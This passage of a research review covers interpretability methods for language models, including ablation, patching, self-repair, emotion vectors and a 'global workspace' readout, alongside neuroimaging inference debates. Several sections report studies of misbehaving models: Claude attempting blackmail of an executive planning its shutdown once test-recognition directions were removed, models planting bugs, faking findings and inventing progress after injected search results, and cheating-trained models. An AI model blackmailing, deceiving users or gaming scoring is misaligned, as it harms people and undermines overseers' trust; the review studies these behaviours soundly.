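The drops are in percentage points. Formal reasoning dominates the overall average because 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations involve two formal tasks. If the four domains had equal weight, the average would be 19.1 points. Many of the formal tasks are similar, such as adding two numbers and adding three. The effect for social reasoning is the smallest and was not statistically significant in either comparison. The effect of social neurons on social tasks had $p$ = 0.074 when compared with their effect on other tasks, and $p$ = 0.146 when compared with the effect of other domains' neurons.

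The team also measured how many top neurons each pair of tasks shared, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. The average was 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. In the smallest model, where each set has 1,311 neurons, these averages would mean about 300 and 76 shared neurons, compared with one or two for random sets. The separation between domains is therefore a matter of degree, since two tasks in one domain still differ in most of their top neurons and tasks in different domains share many more than expected by chance.

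### Why the results differ

| | AlKhamissi and colleagues | Jamaa and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of units | Response to a contrast | Response to a contrast | Estimated effect on the answer |
| Theory-of-mind or social material | 10 stories against 10 | 10 stories against 10 | Nine tasks with 204 to 2,000 pairs each |
| Share changed | Up to 1% of layer outputs | 1% of layer outputs | 0.1% of neurons inside layers |
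| Change | Ablation | Set to zero | Value from the alternative question |
| Scoring | Likeliest candidate answer | Letter that the model writes | Likelier of two continuations |

The first two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested each model separately and found no specific effect in most of them for either reasoning or theory of mind. Jamaa and colleagues tested averages over all their models, where an effect confined to a few could easily disappear. Both studies conflict more with Han's than with each other.

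#### Responding to a task and affecting the answer

A contrast selects units that respond differently to two kinds of text, whether or not the model uses the difference. Attribution patching's score includes a neuron's effect on the answer, so it should be better at finding neurons whose removal harms performance. Han and colleagues tested the neurons on tasks other than the one they had used to select them, so the result is not circular. The contrast's failure also matters for reverse inference, because it means that a unit can respond more during theory-of-mind stories without contributing much to the model's answers. Such a unit could still support what Weiskopf calls predictive inference, but not functional inference.

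The language contrast is also much better than the theory-of-mind contrast. It used 240 examples each of sentences and non-words, which differ in almost every respect that matters for language. The theory-of-mind contrast used only ten belief stories and ten photograph stories, which are much more alike. The researchers averaged activations over all the words in the prompt, including instructions that were the same in both conditions.

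Selecting the top 1% always produces a set of units, even if the ranking is mostly noise. If few units respond to the contrast, a unit with a $d'$ of 0.5 has roughly a 10% chance of getting into the top 1% with ten stories per condition, and a nearly 90% chance with 100. Ten stories per condition are enough to find the theory-of-mind network in a human brain, but AlKhamissi and colleagues suspect that the small number may explain why their theory-of-mind units were scattered over so many layers.

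A contrast with better-matched conditions can find units that matter. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical versions of them in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they used 500 pairs to select the top 1% of units in each of seven models, then zeroed those units and tested the models on another 500 pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The average drop per model ranged from 0.76 to 20.91 points. Drops were not significantly larger for phenomena whose top units were more consistent between two halves of the sentences, which is further evidence that a reliable response is a poor guide to importance.

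#### The controls

Two of the results from Jamaa and colleagues are weaker evidence against the localizers than they seem. Their formula gives the lowest ranks to units whose activation is much lower in the target condition than in the control condition, although the team describes these units as the least involved in the task. A unit with no response would rank in the middle. The bottom 1% may therefore contain units that the model uses for easy sums, or that signal the same difference with the opposite sign, so it isn't surprising that a model needs them for mathematics.

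The arithmetic units' effect on theory-of-mind tests also does not necessarily count against the localizers. The brain's multiple demand network is active in many difficult tasks, so its counterpart in a model should matter for difficult stories too. The arithmetic localizer also had ten times as many items, which may have contributed to the effect. The comparison with random units is harder to dismiss, because disabling either localizer's units impaired performance no more than disabling random units did.

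#### The change and the number of units

Han and colleagues inserted values from a question with the opposite answer, which pushed the model toward the wrong answer. When they repeated the test on Qwen2.5 32B with zero ablation, the drops within a domain were much smaller, ranging from 1.5 points for social reasoning to 8.5 for language. The drops across domains were all between 0.6 and 0.7 points. These were smaller than with patching for three of the four domains, but for language neurons the drop rose from 0.4 to 0.7.

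Their patching method also makes neurons more likely to seem irrelevant to other domains. In the sum "86 + 15", it replaces a language neuron's value with the one the neuron has in "86 + 16". The two sums are grammatically identical, so a neuron for grammatical number would have almost the same value in both, and the replacement would change very little. The model might need the neuron to read the sum, which zero ablation would reveal but patching wouldn't. Zero-ablating language neurons still lowers scores on language tasks by about 12 times as many points as on other tasks. The choice of method therefore explains much of the size of the effects but not the difference between domains.

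The number of units isn't the main reason either. When Han and colleagues patched the top 1% instead of the top 0.1% in the same model, the drop within a domain was still 4.7 times the drop across domains. At 5%, the ratio was 2.6, and tasks in other domains lost 16.6 points. The two percentages also count different kinds of units. A unit in a layer's output carries information accumulated from all the earlier layers, so zeroing it can remove much more than zeroing a neuron inside one layer.

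#### The tests and the scoring

Jamaa and colleagues had the model write the letter of its chosen answer because the answer format varied between tests. The model therefore had to match its answer to a letter, and damage to any part involved in that matching lowers the score, even if the model can still identify where Sally thinks her toy is. AlKhamissi and colleagues avoided this step by comparing the probabilities of the answers themselves, and Han and colleagues likewise compared two continuations.

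Han and colleagues also kept only the questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both versions, which made damage much easier to see. A model that gets 60% on a test with two options is only 10 points above guessing, so its score has little room to fall.

Finally, the studies tested different abilities. All three theory-of-mind tests that Jamaa and colleagues used involve false beliefs. Han's nine social tasks cover emotions, goals, relationships and moral norms, and only one is about what someone believes. In that task, Ali sees a candle inside or outside a bakery, and the model has to determine whether he believes or doubts that it is in the bakery. This doesn't require tracking an outdated belief. Since social reasoning also shows the weakest effect in Han's study, these studies provide little evidence that language models have separate units for tracking false beliefs.

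The two main studies also mean different things by "language". AlKhamissi and colleagues say that a model without its language units can't understand its input and so fails at any task presented in words. Their language units are those that distinguish sentences from gibberish, which are probably necessary for reading any question. Han and colleagues found that language neurons hardly affect other domains. Their language tasks mostly test finer points, such as matching a verb to its subject, and a model can get these wrong and still understand what it reads.

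No experiment has yet isolated the effect of the method used to select units. An experiment could do this by using a contrast and attribution patching to select units in the same models with the same questions, then removing equal numbers of the same kind of unit and scoring the answers the same way.

### Could shared wording explain the four domains?

Tasks in one domain tend to use similar words. Physics questions mention objects and materials, while social questions mention people and feelings. Tasks in the same domain might therefore share neurons because of their vocabulary rather than the reasoning they require.

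Han and colleagues checked this by running the same 46 tasks on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. GPT-2 answered both versions of a language question correctly 77% of the time, but only 3% to 9% of the time in the other three domains, where guessing would give 25%. It usually chose the same answer for both versions. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across domains, mostly because of the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.6 and the effect size was 0.17, compared with at least 0.68 in the large models.

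This shows that the questions alone are not enough to produce the full pattern in every model that reads them. It is less clear that reasoning explains the difference between models. If the word that changes between two versions of a question barely affects GPT-2, attribution patching has little to measure. A large model could respond to that word through a shortcut shared by similar questions rather than by reasoning.

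The second check used four measures of similarity between the tasks' prompts, based on word counts, two kinds of word embeddings, and sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a whole sentence. None of them recovered the four domains as well as the neurons did. The team then tested whether being in the same domain predicted overlap between two tasks after controlling for similarity. With the three word-based measures, pairs of tasks from the same domain overlapped by 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations more than equally similar pairs from different domains. With sentence embeddings, the difference was still significant but only 0.14 standard deviations.

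Much of the pattern could therefore reflect what the questions are about. But 0.14 may be too low, because questions that require the same kind of reasoning are bound to resemble each other in meaning, and controlling for that resemblance removes some of the real effect. However, seven of the nine physics tasks use the same prompt with two worked examples, and the similarity measures may not capture this shared format. Testing whether neurons from these tasks also affect physics questions in a completely different format would help to separate the effects of format from those of reasoning.

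### From causal relevance to a causal role

A unit is causally relevant to a task if changing it changes performance. Its causal role is the operation it carries out, and the same change in performance can be consistent with several roles. The size of the effect can also be misleading, because the rest of the system reacts to the intervention.

Researchers first found such a reaction, called self-repair, in GPT-2 Small, in the circuit that supplies "Anna" at the end of the sentence about Anna, Tom and the coat. Three attention heads do most of the copying of "Anna" to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate all three, later heads change their behaviour and make up part of the loss. Two of these later heads normally make the copied name a less likely output. They suppress it less once the copying stops, which accounts for 39% of the repair.

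Suppose the copying heads raise the score of "Anna" by 3 and the later heads lower it by 2. After the ablation, the later heads lower it by only 0.5. The score falls from 1 to −0.5, a drop of 1.5, half of what the copying heads contributed directly.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in models of several families and sizes when they ablated single heads on ordinary training text. The repair is usually incomplete and varies widely between prompts, and sometimes later parts of the model more than replace what was lost. This happens partly because the model rescales its final activations to a standard size before it predicts a word, so removing one contribution makes the others count for more. A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head does little. Self-repair could make the localizers in the Jamaa study look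 worse than they are, although some repair would also occur after ablating random units.

Interventions on brains can mislead in the opposite direction. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region makes the bird's song break down at once. Permanently destroying the same region also impairs the song, but it then recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs circuits further along that normally receive signals from the region. The recovery shows that the bird can eventually sing without the region, but someone who saw only the silencing experiment might conclude that the region performs an operation essential to singing.

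Ablation in a language model is more like sudden silencing than a permanent lesion, because the weights stay the same and the model has no time to adjust. A researcher could imitate a permanent lesion by removing units and then briefly retraining the model. If performance quickly returned, the initial drop may have come mainly from disruption to other parts of the model, although the model could also have learned a new way to do the task.

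Combining interventions can reveal that one part of a system backs up another. In another experiment that Hu and colleagues recount, researchers silenced part of the motor cortex in mice waiting to make a movement. When they silenced it on one side of the brain, the activity preparing the movement was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced it on both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Each side could evidently restore activity in the other, which silencing only one side would not have established.

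Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a part's role by stating the operation it supposedly performs, then working out what else should change if that is right. Suppose patching a neuron makes a model write "is" instead of "are" after "The keys on the table". The neuron may represent that the subject is plural, or it may just promote the word "are". Both accounts predict the change of verb, but only the first predicts that patching will also shift the model towards "it" when the sentence later requires a choice between "them" and "it". Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that each type of agreement shared between 15% and 23% of its top units with other types of agreement, compared with 6% to 8% for unrelated grammar. Those figures describe which units respond, so patching would still be needed to show that the same units affect both the verb and the pronoun.

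## Deciding whether to attribute a capability to a language model

When a feature labelled "deception" fires in a language model, someone might conclude that the text is about deception, that the model is predicting that a character will deceive someone, that the model is deceiving the person it is talking to, or that the model is able to deceive people. Each conclusion needs evidence that the previous one doesn't, and the feature's label can't provide it.

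### From a topic to a capability

Suppose a model is continuing a story in which a police officer asks a butler where he was at midnight, and a researcher thinks one of the model's features reflects a prediction that the butler will lie. If the feature is active throughout the chapter, it may only reflect the chapter's subject. To test this, the researcher could write two versions with nearly the same vocabulary, one in which the butler is guilty and one in which he has nothing to hide. If the feature reflects the prediction, it should be active just before his answer in the first version but not in the second. Suppressing it at that point in the first version should also make the model more likely to have him answer honestly.

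It is harder to show that the model itself is deceiving a user. In a chat, the model writes the lines of an assistant. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, compare this to an author writing about someone in a novel. The features that help to predict a fictional butler's lie may therefore also help to produce the assistant's. But a real person reads the assistant's words and may believe them, so the activations alone can't show whether the model is deceiving the user.

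To infer deception, researchers also need to know that the answer is misleading, that the model had the correct information, and that the answer depends on what the user will come to believe. Suppose a coding assistant claims that a failed test passed. If it stops making the claim once it learns that the user has seen the results, it was probably deceiving the user. If it keeps making the claim, it may be mistaken. Without such checks, researchers who infer deception from even a selective feature will usually be wrong when lies are rare.

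One successful lie doesn't show that a language model has a general ability to deceive. To establish that, researchers have to vary the topic, the listener and the incentive, and count how often the model succeeds. This is mainly a test of behaviour. Activations can help researchers tell deliberate falsehoods from errors, but they can't replace counting successes across these conditions.

A capability also differs from a propensity, which is how often a model does something when it has the opportunity. If a deception feature stays inactive through thousands of conversations, that is some evidence that the model has a low propensity to deceive, but weak evidence about whether it can.

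### Matching causal claims to evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

1. **Association.** Activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that a probe can read refusal from that layer. It doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal, because something in an earlier layer could cause both.
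2. **Intervention.** Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. This establishes an effect on the prompts tested, but other mechanisms could also produce refusals, and the effect may not extend to new kinds of prompt.
3. **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt where the model complied, a specific change would have made it refuse.

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present, but the simplest ones seem verifiable, since rerunning the prompt with one activation changed shows what that edit would have done. It is much harder to know that the edit changed only what it was meant to change, such as the model's assessment that a request is harmful.

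The same difficulty affects steering. If adding a vector makes a model more honest, researchers can use it to control the model's honesty, but the vector may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the vector works on different kinds of text, affects little besides honesty, and combines predictably with the model's other computations before arguing that it is the model's own variable for honesty.

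Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. This figure depends on how they ranked verbs. They treat "encodes" as a word that can imply a counterfactual claim, but a researcher who uses it to mean only that a probe can recover the information isn't overclaiming. They blame the field's unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

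### Emotion concepts

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters experiencing each emotion, and averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onwards. To get one vector per emotion, they subtracted the average across all emotions from each emotion's average, and removed the directions along which activations varied most in neutral text.

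The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user says he feels great after taking Tylenol. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although only one digit had changed and the user expressed no fear. They also wrote eight prompts that called for a reply with a different emotional tone from the user's message. Activity at the last token before the reply correlated at 0.87 with activity during the reply, compared with 0.59 for the last token of the user's message. The vectors therefore carry information about the coming reply as well as the text so far.

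To test whether the vectors affect choices, the team asked Claude to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, such as formatting data or helping someone commit fraud. They ranked the activities with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. They then steered Claude by adding a vector to its internal activity on the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector had predicted preferences without steering, a pattern that general disruption from the added activity wouldn't produce.

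The team also reports that the vectors influence how often the model resorts to blackmail, flatters users or exploits flaws in how a task is scored. They call the overall phenomenon "functional emotions", meaning behaviour that is modelled on how people act when influenced by an emotion and is driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. They say that this doesn't imply subjective experience, and that the mechanism may be quite different from the one in human brains.

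The researchers also don't claim that Claude has lasting moods. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current phrase, so "afraid" may be active in one sentence and inactive in the next. To look for a longer-lasting signal, the researchers trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. Depending on the kind of dialogue, it picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. They don't rule out a lasting state, because the model could store one in a form that a linear classifier misses, or reconstruct it from earlier tokens when needed.

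### A global workspace

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work largely separately, and information becomes consciously accessible (available for reasoning, action and speech) when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that Claude has a set of representations with similar functions. They take no position on whether it has experiences.

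Their instrument, the Jacobian lens, identifies words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at one token $t$ would affect the final layer at that token and all later ones, and averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

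Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final step gives a score to every token in the model's vocabulary. When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" scores highly in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

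A word can appear in the readout without affecting the task. In one experiment, Claude read passages in Spanish or another language. The language's name appeared in the readout about equally often whether Claude had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or say whether it switched languages partway through. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author Claude named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Claude still continued the passage in Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence. Someone who saw "Spanish" in the readout couldn't tell whether Claude was using it for the current task.

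The readout can also miss a process that is under way. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap didn't move the line breaks. Finding nothing in the readout is therefore weak evidence that a process is absent, and even weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

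Gurnee and colleagues claim that these representations can be reported, deliberately held in mind, used in reasoning and passed to many operations. They don't claim that Claude has the full architecture described by the theory, which includes separate specialised processors competing for entry and recurrent loops that send information back. A language model has no such loops while it computes a single token. The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, and it doesn't show how they relate to one another.

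Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from invited experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that they had several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and that *Verbalizable Representations* changed partly in response to their questions. This scrutiny is useful, but it is different from another laboratory repeating the experiments.

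### Testing Hu's principles on the workspace

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for inferring mechanisms from observations, plus a principle 0 about measurement that applies to all the others. The workspace paper reports experiments relevant to each of them.

| Principle | Evidence from Gurnee and colleagues | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Results depend on how you measure | Several versions of the lens gave similar results | The lens misses concepts without a single-token name |
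| 1. Treat the choice of object (neuron, feature, circuit) as a hypothesis | Swapping the workspace part of a concept changed 61% of answers, and swapping the rest changed 28% | Whether the real workspace is organised by words |
| 2. Separate information that is present from information that is used | Swapping the language changed some tasks but not others | How to predict which tasks will use it |
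| 3. Separate causal relevance from causal role | Swapping "spider" works earlier in the network than swapping "8" | How concepts combine into relations |
| 4. Work out how the parts depend on one another | Disabling 1% of attention heads cut reports of a planted concept from 54% to 9% | What lets a concept enter the workspace |
| 5. Look for what stays the same, and reconsider the object | Key results held in three Claude models | Whether much smaller models have a workspace |

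The evidence for principle 1 is stronger than it looks from the table. The workspace part accounts for only about 10% to 15% of the variance in a concept's representation. When the team swapped the rest but held the workspace part fixed, the 28% fell to 6%, so most of the effect of swapping the rest passed through the workspace.

For principle 3, the team had to rule out the possibility that the "spider" direction contains a trace of "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly. If it did, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should work at the same depth, but swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier. This supports the claim that "spider" is an input to a later step.

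Evidence for principle 5 is weaker because the three models come from one company and probably have much in common. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for stability at more than one level. Individual features may differ between separately trained autoencoders even though together they occupy much the same space. Similarly, a workspace in another company's model might use different directions but have the same overall organisation.

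The principles help to identify what is missing, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough, such as whether a 70% success rate is sufficient to say that the model reasons through these representations. They also can't settle whether the mechanism should be called a "global workspace", because that depends on the definition. Gurnee and colleagues have a good case if the term requires only broad availability for report and reasoning, but not if it requires recurrent loops, which the mechanism lacks however many swaps succeed.

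### Recognising a test

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to a well-known test of AI behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As the model read the emails, "leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the readout, but so did "fake" and "fictional". The researchers selected 28 words and word fragments associated with artificial situations, removed their directions at every token, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

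Without the ablation, Claude stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test 71% of the time, and never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. With the ablation, it stated this only 3% of the time and attempted blackmail 13 times. The team concludes that recognising the test was one cause of Claude's good behaviour, and that removing this recognition revealed a hidden propensity. They add that the modified model still refused in the great majority of runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognition can't be the only cause.

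Removing the directions for "fake" and "testing" makes it harder for the model to say those words, which partly explains the fall in stated recognition. The blackmail result is more informative, but the same directions might also represent a general suspicion of unreliable information. Testing this would require a scenario that contains unreliable information but is clearly not a test. The ablation might also have impaired the model's judgement, and removing the directions for 28 unrelated words of similar strength would help to test that.

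The experiment also illustrates that the absence of a behaviour can be weak evidence that a model is incapable of it. If the unmodified model attempted blackmail in an average of one run out of 200, there would still be a 41% chance of seeing no attempts in 180 runs. The ablation added no instructions on how to blackmail anyone, so the model evidently already had the knowledge it needed. We can't infer from the 13 attempts how often Claude would do this in a real company. A real situation might not activate "fake" either, but it would differ from these six prompts in many other ways.

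### Whose deception?

Similar words appeared in the readout in several other experiments by Gurnee and colleagues.

| Situation | Words in the readout | What was false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reads search results invented by a tester | fake, injection, fraud | The search results |
| Claude reads the blackmail scenario | fake, fictional | The scenario |
| Claude plays an assigned character | fictional, disclaimer | The persona |
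| Claude fails to find a software bug and decides to plant one | panic, fake | Its own finding |
| A model trained on coding cheats begins an ordinary answer | fake, secretly, fraud | Nothing evident in the text |

You therefore can't tell from "fake" alone who is deceiving whom. In the first case, Claude then ignored the search results and reported invented research progress, so the tester and the model had both made things up. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the readout as recognition of the tester's trick. This is plausible because the readout came from within the search results and included "injection" and "poison". In the fourth case, the model's actions show that the deception is its own.

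The last case is the closest to a hidden intention. The team asked four versions of a model to write ordinary code, such as a credit-card number checker, and forced each reply to begin with "I". Words like "secretly" were common in the readouts of the three versions that had some training related to cheating, and almost absent from the readout of the normal version. The requests had nothing to do with deception, so their topic can't explain the difference.

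Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a representation of deceptive intent at the moment the model starts to answer. But the words were already common in the version trained only on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning rewarded it for solving coding tasks. They could reflect an association between coding and cheating learned from those documents, rather than a plan to cheat on this request. Testing whether the model cheats less when the words are removed would help distinguish these explanations.

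The team did a similar test for honesty. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when asked, then evaluated it without asking it to reflect. On transcripts in which an agent had planted a bug, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, but the same ablation had no effect on the original model. This is good evidence that the training worked through those concepts, although the ablation reversed only part of the improvement on a second benchmark. The results don't show that the model is honest in general.

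### Is causal evidence enough?

On one view, a functional attribution requires only causal evidence. If "fear" names a state that plays a certain role in thought and action, and a state in the model plays that role, then that state functions as fear, whether or not the model feels anything.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts this separation but argues that the emotion experiments cover only part of the role. She applies four conditions that the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed for identifying beliefs in language models: the representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across topics, and used by the model to determine its output. Zare finds strong evidence of use, partial evidence of coherence, and too little to establish uniformity. Accuracy has no direct equivalent for emotions, which can be inappropriate but not false. Even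 the evidence of use is limited, because a state that changes a model's preferences may not coordinate attention, memory, appraisal and readiness to act the way fear does.

Causal evidence can therefore be enough, but only if it covers the role that the word implies. "The model used the concept of a spider to answer this question" implies very little beyond what the swaps tested. "The model is afraid" implies much more. So does "the model is deceiving the user", because deception concerns the user's beliefs as well as the model's output.

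An opposing view is that features inherited from human text can never justify an attribution by themselves. A model trained on novels, news and forums has to represent fear and lies to predict what people will write. It is therefore about equally likely to have a deception feature whether or not it will ever deceive anyone, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Sofroniew and colleagues concede part of this point. They extracted their vectors from stories about other characters, and note that the same method could find vectors for hunger or physical soreness.

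This is a good objection to inferring a capability from the existence of a feature, or from its activity while the model reads about someone else. It is weaker against experiments on the model's own choices, because the origin of a representation doesn't determine what the model now uses it for, just as people learn about lying partly from stories. Training can also change how the model uses a representation. Gurnee and colleagues gave the Tylenol prompt to Claude before and after it was trained as an assistant. At the same token in the user's message, the earlier version's readout contained "pain" and "now" for both doses. After training, it contained "safe" for the normal dose and "dangerous" for the overdose.

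## Using recordings to choose between theories of a cognitive process

Recordings can help choose between two theories of how people do something, even if nobody knows what the active brain regions do. *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (Henson, 2006) describes the method. Suppose that, according to one theory, two tasks use different sets of processes, and according to its rival, they use the same process to different degrees. If the tasks produce patterns of brain activity that differ in kind and not only in strength, the result favours the first theory. Henson called this forward inference, but Neurosynth's users give the phrase a different meaning.

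Forward inference depends on the assumption that a process uses the same regions in every condition of an experiment. It doesn't require selective regions, and in the extreme case it doesn't matter which regions differ in activity between conditions.

### One kind of memory or two

Henson's example comes from research on recognition memory. Volunteers study a list of words, then see those words mixed with new ones and decide which were on the list. According to single-process theories, every word has some degree of memory strength, and people answer "old" when that strength exceeds a threshold. According to dual-process theories, people can recognise a word either by recollecting the moment they saw it or by only finding it familiar.

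In a popular version of the task, volunteers answer "remember" if they recall some detail of seeing the word and "know" if it only seems familiar. Dual-process theorists take these answers as signs of recollection and familiarity. Single-process theorists reply that people are applying two thresholds to one scale of memory strength and answering "remember" above the higher one. Behavioural experiments had not settled which theory was right. Henson suggested that brain activity might distinguish them better, because a person's answer combines the effects of all the processes that led to it.

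In 1999 Henson and colleagues scanned 11 volunteers doing this task. A region in the posterior cingulate cortex, near the back of the brain, was more active for "remember" answers than for "know" answers. A region in the right frontal cortex showed the opposite. Both regions were more active when people gave either answer than when they correctly rejected new words.

The comparison with new words matters because a single process could produce some differences between regions. The table gives invented activity levels for new words, "know" answers and "remember" answers, in that order.

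| Region 1 | Region 2 | Can one strength scale explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2, 4 | Yes, if region 2 responds more strongly |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0, −1, −2 | Yes, if strength excites region 1 and inhibits region 2 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2, 1 | Not if each region's activity steadily rises or steadily falls with strength |

Henson's result resembles the last row. He also warned against the common shortcut of concluding that two regions respond differently because each passes the significance threshold in a different condition. A region that misses the threshold may still be active, so researchers need to test directly whether the difference between conditions varies between regions.

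#### Could the single-process theory absorb the result?

The last row rules out a single strength scale only if neither region responds most to medium strength. Henson's team suspected that the right frontal region might. When a word seems familiar but brings back no details, people may check their memory more carefully before answering. They would do this most often when a memory's strength is near the threshold between "old" and "new".

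They tested this in a second study by asking people how confident they were. If the frontal region tracked memory strength, its activity should have changed steadily from confident "new" answers, through unsure "new" and unsure "old" answers, to confident "old" ones. If it tracked checking, it should have been most active for both kinds of unsure answer. The results matched the second prediction. The posterior cingulate remained most active for confident "old" answers.

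A single-process theorist can therefore explain both studies by combining one scale of memory strength with a checking process. Henson (2006), in *What Has (Neuro)Psychology Told Us About the Mind (So Far)?*, points out that this is a new theory. It has two processes, although only one is a memory process. So the first study counted against the claim that "remember" and "know" answers differ only in the amount of one process, but it didn't settle the original question of whether people have one kind of memory or two.

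The evidence from the first study has other weaknesses. The team hadn't designed the study to test these theories, and Henson applied it to the debate later. He acknowledges that significance tests must account for how researchers chose the regions, and that this was a problem in his examples. Someone who searches the brain for one region that is more active for "remember" responses and another that is more active for "know" responses has already selected for the crossover. The experimenters also sorted the words into conditions by the volunteers' answers, so they couldn't ensure that remembered words were otherwise like the merely familiar ones.

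By 2006, Henson thought that later studies favoured the view that there are two kinds of memory. Those studies had separated frontal activity, which seemed to reflect decisions, from two other patterns. Activity in the perirhinal cortex, in the temporal lobe, decreased with familiarity and didn't seem to depend on confidence. Activity in the hippocampus and parts of the parietal and posterior cingulate cortex seemed to reflect recollection.

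This is better evidence than the 1999 result because it takes checking into account. A single-process theorist could still propose that one region responds gradually to memory strength while another responds only to very strong memories. To rule this out, researchers would need to find a crossover like the one in the table's last row, in regions that don't reflect checking.

#### When the linking assumption fails

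The linking assumption is false for some parts of the brain. A picture mostly to the left of where you are looking activates the right visual cortex more than the left, and a picture mostly to the right does the opposite. If both sides respond to both pictures, the results can meet Henson's criteria, even though the two sides do the same kind of processing on different parts of the scene.

Experimenters can avoid this mistake by matching the conditions in everything except the process in question. But if a process such as recollection can use different brain regions depending on what people recollect, a difference in content could look like a difference in process. One of Henson's questions for further research is whether the assumption is reasonable.

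### Coltheart's challenge

In *What has functional neuroimaging told us about the mind (so far)?*, published the same year, the psychologist Max Coltheart (2006) claimed that no imaging study had yet produced data that could distinguish between competing psychological theories. He invited neuroscientists to prove him wrong. Roskies (2009) quotes his terms in *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships*. A successful reply needs two theories stated entirely in psychological language. One must predict a certain pattern of imaging data, the other must predict its absence, and a study must show which prediction is correct. The result doesn't have to be conclusive, as long as it makes one theory more likely to be true than the other.

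Carlo Umiltà replied with studies of attention. People can direct their attention deliberately, or something sudden can capture it. Umiltà argued that imaging shows different brain networks for these two kinds of attention, which supports the theory that they depend on separate cognitive systems rather than a single one. Coltheart answered that these were theories about the brain, because Umiltà's argument would be unchanged if "cognitive system" were replaced with "brain system". Roskies objects that replacing the term changes what the theories are about, just as replacing "whales" with "octopuses" changes what a sentence is about without showing that the original was about octopuses.

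John Jonides and colleagues offered studies of working memory, which holds information in mind for a short time. Verbal and visual tasks had activated different regions, which seemed to support the theory that they use separate systems. Coltheart objected that this theory didn't predict the result, because if both tasks had activated the same regions, its supporters could have said that the two systems shared a location. He also said that nobody had defended the rival theory of a single system, which is a good reason not to count the studies as settling a real dispute.

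Roskies argues that nobody could meet the challenge as Coltheart stated it. A purely psychological theory describes inputs, outputs and functions, so it can't predict where activity will appear without a bridging principle, such as the principle that activity in different structures is evidence of different functions. Coltheart said he accepted some systematic mapping from function to structure, so Roskies thinks he should allow such principles. Given that example principle, the attention studies support separate systems, and she concludes that the revised challenge has been met.

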